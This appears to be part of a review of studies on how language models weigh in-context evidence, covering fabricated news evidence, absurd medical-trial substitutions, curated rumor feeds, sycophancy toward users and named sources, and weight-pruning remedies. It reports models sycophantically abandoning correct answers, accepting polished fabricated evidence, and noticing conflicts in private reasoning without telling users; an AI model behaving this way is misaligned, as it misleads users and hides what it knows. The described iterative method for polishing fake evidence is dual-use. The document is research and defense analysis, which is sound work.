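- Edits to support and style added information or scientific references, or made the text more objective, more technical or more confident. Their effect was neutral or negative compared with the control.
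- Edits to relevance added keywords, put a line at the top stating which question the text was about, or added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious. They raised the win rate substantially.

Adding a sentence that plainly stated the conclusion, which is close to a bare assertion, made models more likely to adopt a paragraph's answer, while adding scientific references didn't. Wan and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to relevance and little to the features people use to judge credibility.

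Some of what they call style is really support. A reference to a study can be evidence, though a technical tone usually isn't. But the models may have been reasonable to ignore the added references, since Claude Instant had inserted them on request and the models couldn't look them up. The paragraphs were also real web texts that already contained arguments and figures, so one more reference may have added little. The appearance of support didn't help in this test, but we can't conclude that models ignore good reasons, because nobody checked whether the winning paragraphs had better arguments.

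Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with which paragraphs the models sided with in their answers, so asking a model what persuades it was a poor way to predict its answers.

Later results fit parts of this account. Tan and colleagues found that models prefer passages similar to the question, and more recent work found that rewritten documents lose their advantage when the compared documents have kept the answer equally often. Sun and colleagues showed newer models a passage supporting the model's own answer and another contradicting it. The models scored 1.8 to 13.2 points higher when the contradicting passage was implausible, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that models simply trust the more plausible text. However, the score rewards naming both answers, and an absurd alternative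 may just be easier to tell apart from the model's own answer than a subtle one.

### Reasons, or what comes with them

An explanation changes several things at once, and these studies only partly separate them. Length is the easiest to separate. Anagnostidis and Bulian's arguments were longer than the bare answers and had less influence, so extra words don't automatically persuade. Sun and colleagues matched the length of the explained passages directly.

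The explained and repeated passages have matching lengths, but they don't state the claim equally often. In Sun and colleagues' Kodimunai example, three of the five sentences in the explained passage say that residents now work in the new fields, while the repeated passage would say so about six times. Since repetition is persuasive on its own, some of the explanation's effect could come from these restatements. The effect could also be larger than it looks, because the explained passage was compared with one that states the claim more often.

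Relevance is harder to rule out. The plain passage says that many residents work in IT and similar fields, which doesn't quite answer a question about the most common occupation. GPT-4o was given the question and both answers when it wrote the explanation, and the explained passage answers the question much more directly. Going by Wan and colleagues' results, that alone should make a model more likely to adopt the passage's answer. The two-passage task gives some evidence against relevance as the cause, since the explained passage should have gained there too, and it didn't.

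None of the three studies compares good reasons with bad ones for the same claim. Such a test would need pairs of passages with the same length, the same number of statements of the claim and the same fit to the question, where only one passage's reasons support the answer. Kim and colleagues came close with passages that reached the right answer by guesswork, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as much as proper evidence did. Reasoning time may matter as well. Anagnostidis and Bulian read off the probability of each option immediately, and Wan and colleagues asked for a bare "yes" or "no", so neither let the model reason through the argument before answering. Sun and colleagues had models write an explanation before choosing, but they list exact scores for explained passages only for the five open models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.2, whose results for those passages appear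 only in a chart, may be better at telling a sound explanation from an invented one.

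## Fabricated evidence that models find credible

The studies of explanations compared a claim that had support with the same claim on its own, but none of them varied how convincing the support was. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, did this for 4,800 false claims. Weak support had almost no effect, while polished support moved models from disbelief to belief. (This is a different group from Wan, Wallace and Klein, who tested real web paragraphs.)

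### Weak and polished support for the same false claim

Wan and colleagues took 1,600 news articles, 200 from each of eight fields, including health, sports and politics. From each article, GPT-4.1 wrote an easy false claim with obvious errors, a medium one that mixed true and false details, and a hard one that stayed close to the article but misled the reader. One of the claims was that a solar eclipse could disrupt phones and internet across Latin America for several hours.

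GPT-4.1 then wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, and for up to five rounds it criticized them for signs of inauthenticity and rewrote them. The first drafts resembled casual online comments. For the eclipse claim, one draft was a remark from someone surprised that an eclipse could affect phones. After three rounds, it had become a description of a Chilean television segment in which astronomers explained the danger.

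The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table gives the average ratings for the hard claims.

| Model | Claim alone | First drafts | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
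| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical than the claim alone did, and moved no model by more than about 0.2 points. Bayes' rule would suggest roughly this, since a stranger's surprised comment is about as likely to appear whether or not the claim is true. GPT-5 also mostly rejected the bare claims when asked whether it believed them, which fits the idea that the high following rates in Jeripity Venkata's test came partly from obedience.

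Revision changed several things at once. The average piece grew from 23 words to 51, the share mentioning a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share naming one of five well-known news organizations rose from 1% to 27%. The experiment therefore can't show whether models responded to the extra detail, the authority of the news organizations or the length.

Wan and colleagues report that the evidence raised belief by 93% on average, but a percentage exaggerates the change on a scale that starts at 1. On the easy claims, GPT-5's rating rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still on the side of disbelief. A clearer measure is how often a model rated a false claim above 3. On the hard claims, GPT-5 did so 4.7% of the time with the claim alone, 1.0% with the first drafts of the evidence and 74.4% after three revisions.

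Wan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, because Qwen2.5-72B gave higher ratings than Qwen2.5-32B. But the larger model also gave higher ratings without any evidence, and three rounds of revision raised its ratings less (by 1.29 points against 1.79). The evidence for an effect of reasoning is stronger, though it comes from a single model. Qwen-turbo's initial ratings were slightly lower with reasoning on than with it off, but its final ratings were 0.69 points higher. They suggest that a reasoning model prioritizes the consistency of an argument over checking it against what the model knows. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for a rating "based on the provided evidence", and a model that reasons longer may follow that instruction more closely.

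### Whether the belief was a mistake

Wan and colleagues describe these results as evidence overriding what models know. Their own checks make that doubtful for many of the claims.

Two experts in misinformation rated 200 pieces of the evidence without looking anything up. The average rating was 3.79 out of 5, and 89.5% of the pieces scored 3 or more. Wan and colleagues count a 3 as credible, although their scale describes it as "not fully convincing". The experts rated the evidence and not the claims, but if specialists find a passage credible without a search engine, a model that can't search either has some reason to believe it. The main objection is the Bayesian one that a polished passage proves little when anyone can produce one in seconds. On that view, both the models and the experts should have been more suspicious.

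The fabricated evidence may also not have contradicted anything the models knew. The articles came from a dataset designed to avoid texts that models have seen in training, and Wan and colleagues did not test whether a model knew the true version of each story. General knowledge is enough to reject the eclipse claim but helps little with a subtly altered report of a particular match. GPT-5's average rating after three revisions was 4.08 on hard sports claims but 3.21 on hard health claims. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, but a model also has far more general knowledge to check a health claim against.

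Without that knowledge, a low rating for a bare claim may just reflect suspicion of unsupported news. The test contains no true claims, so its ratings can't show whether a model knows a claim is false or is only suspicious of it.

In a smaller test, Wan and colleagues used 250 false claims from 16 existing collections, all of which GPT-4.1 had identified as false. After three revisions, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.65 to 3.02, and it rated 42.8% of the claims above 3. This is well below the 74.4% for the hard claims, but it suggests that polished evidence can also make a model more likely to accept claims it would otherwise reject.

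Fabricated evidence sometimes changed the models' advice as well as their beliefs. Wan and colleagues wrote 800 questions that a reader of the claims might ask, such as whether to get vaccinated. After reading the evidence, GPT-5 changed its advice in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 37.6%. The questions came only from claims that had already fooled GPT-5, so the share would be lower across all claims.

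### A warning placed before the evidence

Wan and colleagues propose a defense called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A separate model reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might influence people, and writes a warning, which the tested model sees just before the evidence. The table shows GPT-5's average rating of the hard claims after three revisions, for each model that wrote the warnings.

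| Warning written by | GPT-5's rating |
|---|---|
| No warning | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 |
| GPT-5 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 |

The best warnings undid a little over half of the rise from 1.94, and GPT-5 still rated 35.6% of the claims above 3. GPT-4.1 wrote those warnings and had also written the false evidence. Wan and colleagues think a model may be better at recognizing deception like its own, and an attacker is unlikely to use the same model as the defender.

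A larger problem is that the warning model was told to warn about any evidence that implied the claim was true, which honest evidence also does. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. This shows that GPT-5 can recognize support for a claim, but Wan and colleagues take it as a sign that deceptive intent is easy to detect. They tested the warnings only on false claims, so we don't know how often the warnings would stop a model from accepting a true one.

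Some warnings went beyond intent and disputed the claim itself. In response to the false claim that X-rays of a portrait had revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie to be a woman, one warning stated that no credible scholarship supports this. The warning model was checking the claim against its own knowledge, which may be why the choice of model mattered so much.

### Medical trials of a bowling ball

*The Facade of Truth* leaves open what the models knew. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used common knowledge that any capable model has, such as that a bowling ball is not a medicine. The study started from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical research. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and comes with the randomized trials that answer it, about two on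 average.

They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials, which produced 809 altered questions. The replacements were invented words, unrelated real treatments, everyday objects such as a SIM card, and toxic or illegal substances such as mustard gas. The method resembles the name swaps of Longpre and colleagues, but here the swap doesn't change the answer. The text therefore contains no traces of a different answer, and the only warning sign is that the treatment makes no sense.

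Nine models answered the questions, with "Uncertain" as an option. Without the trials, they chose "Uncertain" more often when the treatment had been altered. With the trials, they gave largely the same answers as for the real treatments, whatever the replacement. Even when Mo and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged skepticism, altering the treatment raised the "Uncertain" rate by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Size, reasoning and extra medical training made no consistent difference.

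The models' written reasoning showed little hesitation. When the trials concerned a toxic substance, up to 80% of replies showed no sign of noticing anything odd. Of the replies that did notice, one questioned whether a trial of cocaine as an HIV treatment could be valid, and another tried to make sense of a SIM card by supposing it was a flat, possibly absorbable material.

These results don't all count against the models. The questions ask what the given studies found, so an answer that reports the finding reads them correctly. When the treatment's name is an invented word, the answer is also sensible, because two randomized trials are good evidence about an unfamiliar drug. And for 46.3% of the questions the right answer was "no difference", which can be believable even for an absurd treatment. It would be odd to run a trial comparing a bowling ball with a placebo, but a finding that the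 ball did no better would fit common sense.

A reply about mustard gas that never mentions the danger is harder to excuse. A careful doctor would report the finding and add that something must be wrong with the trial. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should question a text instead of following it, but they found that the models almost never questioned the text they were given.

Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read about trials of a toaster. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a word stood for a treatment or an everyday object. After about six mentions in the altered trials, the classifier labeled "toaster" a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through unrelated trial sentences. They interpret the shift as the text overwriting the model's knowledge, but a human reader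 would also start to think of the toaster as the thing under test, without forgetting what a toaster is.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on small models, with little effect. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence in advance. In the second, the model answered from its own knowledge, then saw that answer beside the trials. Both remedies made the models' reasoning more alert and their answers slightly more uncertain, but the models still usually accepted the trials. Mo and colleagues conclude that the solution probably lies in training.

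### What the model believed beforehand

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) sorted claims by each model's initial view to see whether firm opinions were harder to change. They asked seven models repeatedly, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted a model as confident only if it always gave the same verdict. (This is a different group from Sun, Bai and Dredze, who tested explanations.)

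The claims came from collections of real fact-checks, including those of PolitiFact and Snopes. If a model's verdict was right, the model then received misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had made by changing names in the real evidence or reversing its meaning. If the verdict was wrong, the model received the accurate evidence. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts each model kept and the percentage of wrong ones it corrected.

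| Model | Kept right verdict, confident | Kept right verdict, unsure | Corrected wrong verdict, confident | Corrected wrong verdict, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 48.5 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 60.8 | 29.8 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 | 55.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 57.6 |
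| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 40.2 |

All seven models corrected a wrong verdict more often when they were unsure of it, as Bayes' rule predicts, though the difference was tiny for Mistral-7B. The effect of confidence was weaker for right verdicts. Five models gave up a right verdict less often when they were confident in it, though the difference was slight for Phi-4. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Llama3-8B, gave up a right verdict more often when they were confident in it.

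Sun and colleagues combine the two abilities in a score:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

Here the persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that a model keeps after seeing misleading evidence. A model that always follows the evidence and a model that always ignores it both have a margin of 0, so a positive margin requires some ability to tell good evidence from bad. Sun and colleagues add the margins for confident and unsure verdicts. The total was positive only for DeepSeek-V3 (+0.235) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.085), and lowest for Llama3-8B (−0.661). Accuracy without evidence predicted these results poorly. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of the claims without evidence, against 64.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but after misleading evidence both were right on only about 45%.

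The negative margins mean that several models changed right verdicts when shown misleading evidence more readily than they changed wrong ones when shown accurate evidence. When GPT-4o-mini was confident, it changed 59.8% of its right verdicts but only 24.7% of its wrong ones. This resembles Jin and colleagues' finding that strong models hold on to their wrong answers more firmly, and it weakens the case that models give up wrong answers at least as easily as right ones.

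However, the two kinds of evidence were not equally persuasive. GPT-4o had rewritten the misleading evidence specifically to contradict the truth, while the accurate evidence was real text that may have addressed the claim less directly. The models' confidence may also be misleading, because most of their confident correct verdicts were rejections of false claims (86% for Mistral-7B). A model that rejects every claim would look confident and well informed on those.

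Sun and colleagues also tested 3,995 true claims about events too recent for the models to know. Llama3-8B corrected 94.8% of its confident wrong verdicts on these claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 28.7%. They conclude that models accept new facts more readily than corrections to old beliefs, but some of their odds don't match their percentages. For GPT-4o-mini's unsure verdicts, they report odds of correction of 9.23 for new facts and 0.35 for old ones, whereas the percentages imply about 2.1 and 1.4. Because every claim about recent events was true, a model that accepted every claim that came with evidence would have scored 100%.

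Their remedy is to compare how steady a model's answers are with and without the evidence over several runs, and to use the unaided answer only if it is clearly steadier. The method beat all the alternatives on four of the six models tested. Overall accuracy on an even mix of accurate and misleading evidence was between 57% and 63% across the six, compared with 50% for random guessing between true and false.

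### Whether the model tells the user

A user who has unknowingly supplied a false document is better off if the model points out that the document conflicts with what it knows, whichever answer it then gives. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* measures how often models do this. It starts with 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics, and keeps the 86 that every tested model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document and that had a wrong answer plausible enough to defend.

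A language model expanded that wrong answer into a supporting document, written as a casual post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific article. In a simple version of the test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B read the encyclopedia version, chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. They usually chose the document's answer, although they had known the right one, and only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings.

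Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict much more often in their private reasoning than in the answer, so a user who sees only the answer would miss it. Models that mentioned the conflict usually kept their own answer, but Gemini and Qwen in particular sometimes pointed it out and then followed the document anyway.

In the main test, the documents were part of realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it went ahead it was less likely to mention the conflict. Those two were the only models that complied less often when the stakes were higher. Only Claude clearly became more cautious as the document looked more authoritative, which the researchers had expected of a careful model.

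Plausibility had a larger effect on whether models flagged a document than stakes or format did. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This difference is partly built into the measure, because the same models rated plausibility, and a model will rate a document as implausible if it recognizes it as false. Models also occasionally raised a conflict when the document was correct, so not every warning reflects real knowledge. Still, the models tended not to flag the errors that a user would be least likely to catch.

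### True statements that add up to an unsupported conclusion

True evidence can also mislead. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave models feeds of truthful posts that someone could have selected and arranged to suggest a rumor. They used 1,090 rumors that had circulated on Twitter during six news events, including the 2015 attack on the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*. No single post established the rumor. For example, one rumor was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of that attack. The posts placed him at the scene when it began and later reported his death, but didn't identify the first victim.

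Each of 14 models first summarized the feed without knowing the rumor, then judged whether the feed supported it. Twelve of them accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Commercial models accepted 74.4% on average, and open ones 70.3%. Hu and colleagues also found that careful arrangement raised acceptance, as revision did in *The Facade of Truth*. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with feeds that one model wrote from a single prompt.

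Some of this acceptance may be reasonable, because several true clues can together make a conclusion likely even if none of them proves it. A rumor in the dataset isn't necessarily false either. The error lies partly in how certain the models were. In 56 of the 84 model-event combinations, at least half of all runs ended in acceptance after the model had rated its confidence in its own summary at 0.8 or higher, though this rating didn't apply to the rumor itself. The feed is also much weaker evidence than it seems, because someone had chosen the posts to point in one direction and the models had no way of knowing this.

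Asking more models didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same feed, then either took a majority vote or had a judge model review the five reports alongside the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% either way. The five copies had all seen the same posts, so they were not independent.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a post's influence on a model shows if the post is real evidence. They measured how far each post on its own moved a model's belief in the rumor. Removing the most influential post from a feed lowered belief more than removing a random one. But in artificial worlds where they could check every fact, valid evidence changed the models' beliefs in much the same way as misleading arrangements did, so a large change in belief doesn't show that the evidence is misleading.

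Hu and colleagues' proposed defense labels what each post states and what a reader would have to assume, removes the assumptions, and warns the model if no single post still supports the claim. Across four models, this improved decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Unlike Wan and colleagues, they also tested their defense on ordinary claims. Its main weakness is that it requires a single post to support the claim. This rule suits most of the test claims, which concerned a single fact such as a number or a name, but it would also flag a sound conclusion that a careful reader could reach only by combining several posts.

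## Who makes the claim: user, document or named source

Researchers call it *factual sycophancy* when a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. One explanation is that training on human approval has taught models to agree with the person they are talking to. Another is that a model treats the user's message as evidence, like any other text in the prompt, and gives it too much weight. Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing only who makes the false claim. *BASIL*, the Bayesian test of sycophancy, uses the same distinction.

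In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran such a test on four recent commercial models. They also argue for judging updates by the support available at the time.

### The same wrong answer from different speakers

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with up to ten options each. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and asked them again with a claim endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored highest. The table shows how they attributed the claim.

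| Speaker | Example |
|---|---|
| User | "I believe the answer is C." |
| Neutral third party | "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C." |
| Expert | "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is C." |
| Reference work | "A peer-reviewed reference gives the answer as C." |
| Several sources | "Two independent subject experts agree that the answer is C." |
| Lookup tool | The model calls a tool that looks up answers, and the tool returns C. |

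Models followed the wrong claim from every kind of source, but they followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, which the approval explanation doesn't predict. The lookup tool was among the most influential sources, but most models followed the claim nearly as often when the user only said that a tool had returned it. The pattern was the same when the claim challenged an answer the model had already given.

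Models followed the user slightly more often than the neutral third party. This could reflect some deference to the user. It could also be because the third party's answer reaches the model secondhand, and Jhang found that models give secondhand statements slightly less weight.

Shapira and colleagues also gave an unnamed source a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%, and models followed its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives these sources likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 9 and 81. A model that starts out 95% sure of its own answer should therefore keep it against the 20% and 50% sources but switch to the 90% source's answer. So models may have been justified in adopting some of the 90% source's wrong answers. But if half of that source's errors fell on the tempting option, its ratio would be only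 18, and the model should narrowly keep its own answer.

### User against professor, and who sees the answer

In another test, the user endorsed one wrong option and an outside source, such as a university professor, endorsed a different one in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues swapped the options and the order of the two statements to cancel out their effects. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin. The comparison excludes replies in which a model kept its own answer, so it doesn't measure how often models change their answers.

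A model might still agree with users because they will read the reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. They said in both cases that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases.

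The models could have produced this result by ignoring the instructions about the audience. Shapira and colleagues therefore asked them who would receive the reply, and added a side decision whose best choice depended on the recipient. In one version, the model could take 0.4 points for certain, or 0.8 points that counted only if the user received the response. The models identified the audience correctly and used that information when it affected their score.

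The test makes it unlikely that models adjust their agreement based on who will see the answer. But it can't rule out the approval explanation, because training could have left models with a fixed habit of agreeing with users that operates even when the user won't see the answer.

### Resisting users and accepting corrections

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that a model had first answered incorrectly, and had the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. These made up half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's 27%. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

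Opus 5 gave in to users much less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. A model that accepted every true claim and rejected every false one would score 50% on this test, and neither model came close to that with the credible source. Sonnet 5 accepted 98% of that source's claims, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones, even though it had known the right answers. Opus 5 accepted 27%, which is harder to interpret because it could have accepted about half of the true claims and almost none of the false ones, or 27% of each.

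The gap between the two models might only reflect how confident each is in its answers, since a more confident model will resist claims from any source. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed the behavior of individual models by adding system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. For two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it reads the prompt.

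These remedies all targeted deference to users, but they also made models less likely to adopt answers from credible sources. The drops in deference to users and to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. A remedy could therefore score well on a test that only measures resistance to users even if it made a model resist credible sources too.

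### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviors share internal machinery, Shapira and colleagues disabled a small part of each open model. They first collected 512 cases in which the model had given up a correct answer because a user suggested a wrong option or questioned the right one. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those replies. The estimate uses the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a reply improbable:

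predicted rise in loss from removing weight w = −w × (slope of the loss as w changes)

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. They made a similar estimate for ordinary answers and instructions, protected the weights that mattered most for those, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million.

The table shows how often each model gave way on new questions from the same two datasets, in percent.

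| User's message | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the 512 cases | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| User insists after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User insists and offers a reason | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed these rates by less than one point. On 12 tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples, neither model lost more than 4 points.

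Shapira and colleagues chose the weights using only cases with users, but the models also became less responsive to sources described as reliable. The next table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim and speaker | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| True, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
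| False, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the procedure reduced useful updating more than harmful updating. The effect of true claims fell by about half, and the effect of false ones fell by 35% to 40%. In Qwen, the effect of false claims fell more.

The original figures also show how much weight these models give to a bare assertion. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270. A source known to be right 90% of the time on a five-option question would justify multiplying them by only 36.

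Shapira and colleagues then selected weights again, using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of these weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the earlier sycophancy selection. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave matches of 70% and 85%, while weights selected for recalling facts matched only about 1%. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore share some weights, but most of the selected weights differed, so part of sycophancy may be specific to users.

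The shared part may also do something simpler than weigh evidence. Most of these prompts name an option, and some of the weights may just make the model more likely to repeat an option it has read. Llama's results fit this explanation, since removing the weights cut the effect of claims that endorsed an answer by 35% to 53%, but cut the effect of messages that only cast doubt on the model's answer by only 11% to 17%. In Qwen, however, both effects fell by about the same amount.

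Removing the weights didn't consistently reduce other kinds of flattery. For example, positive feedback on a user's arguments became less common in Llama but more common in Qwen. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be several different problems.

### A label is not an argument

In these experiments, a claim counts as well supported if it has an impressive label. The sentence mentioning the peer-reviewed reference quotes nothing from it and gives no reason to believe the answer. Except in the lookup tool test, anyone who writes the prompt can add such a label, as Kawada and Kellis warned. Models also showed little resistance to a user who only reported a tool's result.

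The results therefore show that models respond to claimed authority, but not whether they respond to good reasons. We don't know if a model would accept a user's claim backed by a sound argument over a professor's claim without one, or if a bad argument would make it less likely to accept the professor's claim.

The messages in the last row of the table on giving way come closest to arguments, but their reasons support the user's answer hardly more than insistence does. In one, the user claims that the wording of the question rules out the other choices. In another, the user claims that "the relevant principle" points to their answer but doesn't name the principle. Qwen still gave way to these messages 72.1% of the time, compared with 38.1% when the user insisted without a reason. For Llama, the rates were 89.7% and 84.7%. The result held on a third dataset.

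Empty reasons also made one of the system prompts less effective. The prompt told the model to consider whether the user's claim was correct before agreeing. It cut the rate at which Llama gave way to plain insistence from 84.7% to 25.1%, but when the insistence came with an empty reason, the rate fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Anagnostidis and Bulian, by contrast, found that models followed another model's answer less often when it came with an argument. Their arguments had content, though, so a model could find something wrong in them. Shapira and colleagues didn't include sound reasons, so we can't tell whether these two models would have given way to them more often than to empty ones.

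### A user and a document together

An assistant that searches the web often has a user's opinion and a retrieved document in the same prompt. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families respond to claims from these two sources. The test uses 1,221 common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA and 1,319 multiple-choice arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each question appears in 13 versions: one without any claim, four with a true or false claim from either a user or a document, and eight with claims from both, in either order.

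The claims were very short. For example, one question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the correct option is a bank. The user's false claim is "The answer is department store, I assume," and the document's claim replaces "I assume" with "documents say".

Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct claim from a user or a document raised a model's odds of answering correctly, and divided the user's effect by the document's. The document helped more (a ratio below 1) in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average ratio was 0.895, so the preference for documents was usually mild. The ratio ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning to 1.55 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

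Further training to follow instructions lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models. If that training mainly taught models to please users, the ratio should have risen. But the ratio only compares the two sources, so deference to users could have grown while deference to documents grew faster.

Models also resisted false claims from users more often than from documents. In one comparison, they kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% of the time when a document did. They accepted corrections much more often, 87% of the time from users and 90% from documents. Depending on the dataset and the source, 67% to 96% of the models accepted most true claims but failed to resist most false ones.

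Part of the difference between users and documents may come from the wording. The simple user claims used verbs such as "assume", "suppose" and "reckon", while the documents used "state" or "indicate". Du, Kümpel and colleagues found that models follow claims with the weaker verbs less often.

In a second set of claims, GPT-4o worked the question's own words into the sentence: a revolving door "also serves as a security measure at a department store, from what I recall". These sentences offer no more evidence than the short ones, but models reading them relied less on their own knowledge. The difference between users and documents also nearly disappeared, with ratios of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two datasets. Li and colleagues think that natural, relevant wording makes it less clear who is speaking. The users' wording was also less hesitant in this set, which may explain some of the change.

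The order of the claims mattered more than who made them. On CommonsenseQA, when the document came first and the user second, the models' median reliance was 29.1% on the user and 21.7% on the document. When the user came first, it was 19.9% on the user and 35.8% on the document. The arithmetic problems showed the same pattern, so models relied most on whichever claim was next to the question. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) reports the same bias toward the answer proposed last, and finds that models agree with the user more when the user's opinion comes last. But Yang and colleagues found that models favor earlier evidence, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the setup.

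### Which sources win against each other

When a model already knows the answer, its knowledge affects how readily it follows any source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) removed that influence by asking only about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and events. They showed 13 open models two tables about the same subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had them choose between the two values. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, person or social media account, and measured how much this shifted the probabilities of the two answers.

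All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individual people and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only a weak effect. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Most answers matched the models' behavior, but the preference was significantly reversed in 38 of 195 comparisons.

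Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues pitted a government agency against social media accounts in three ways and measured how many percentage points each one shifted the models' preference.

| What supports the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, with the table printed twice | 33.9 |
| One account, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

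Every model switched to the social media answer in the first two cases and kept the government's answer in the third. Copies add no evidence, so the first and third rows should match and the second should be zero. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect by 78% to 79%.

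### Where the three studies agree and clash

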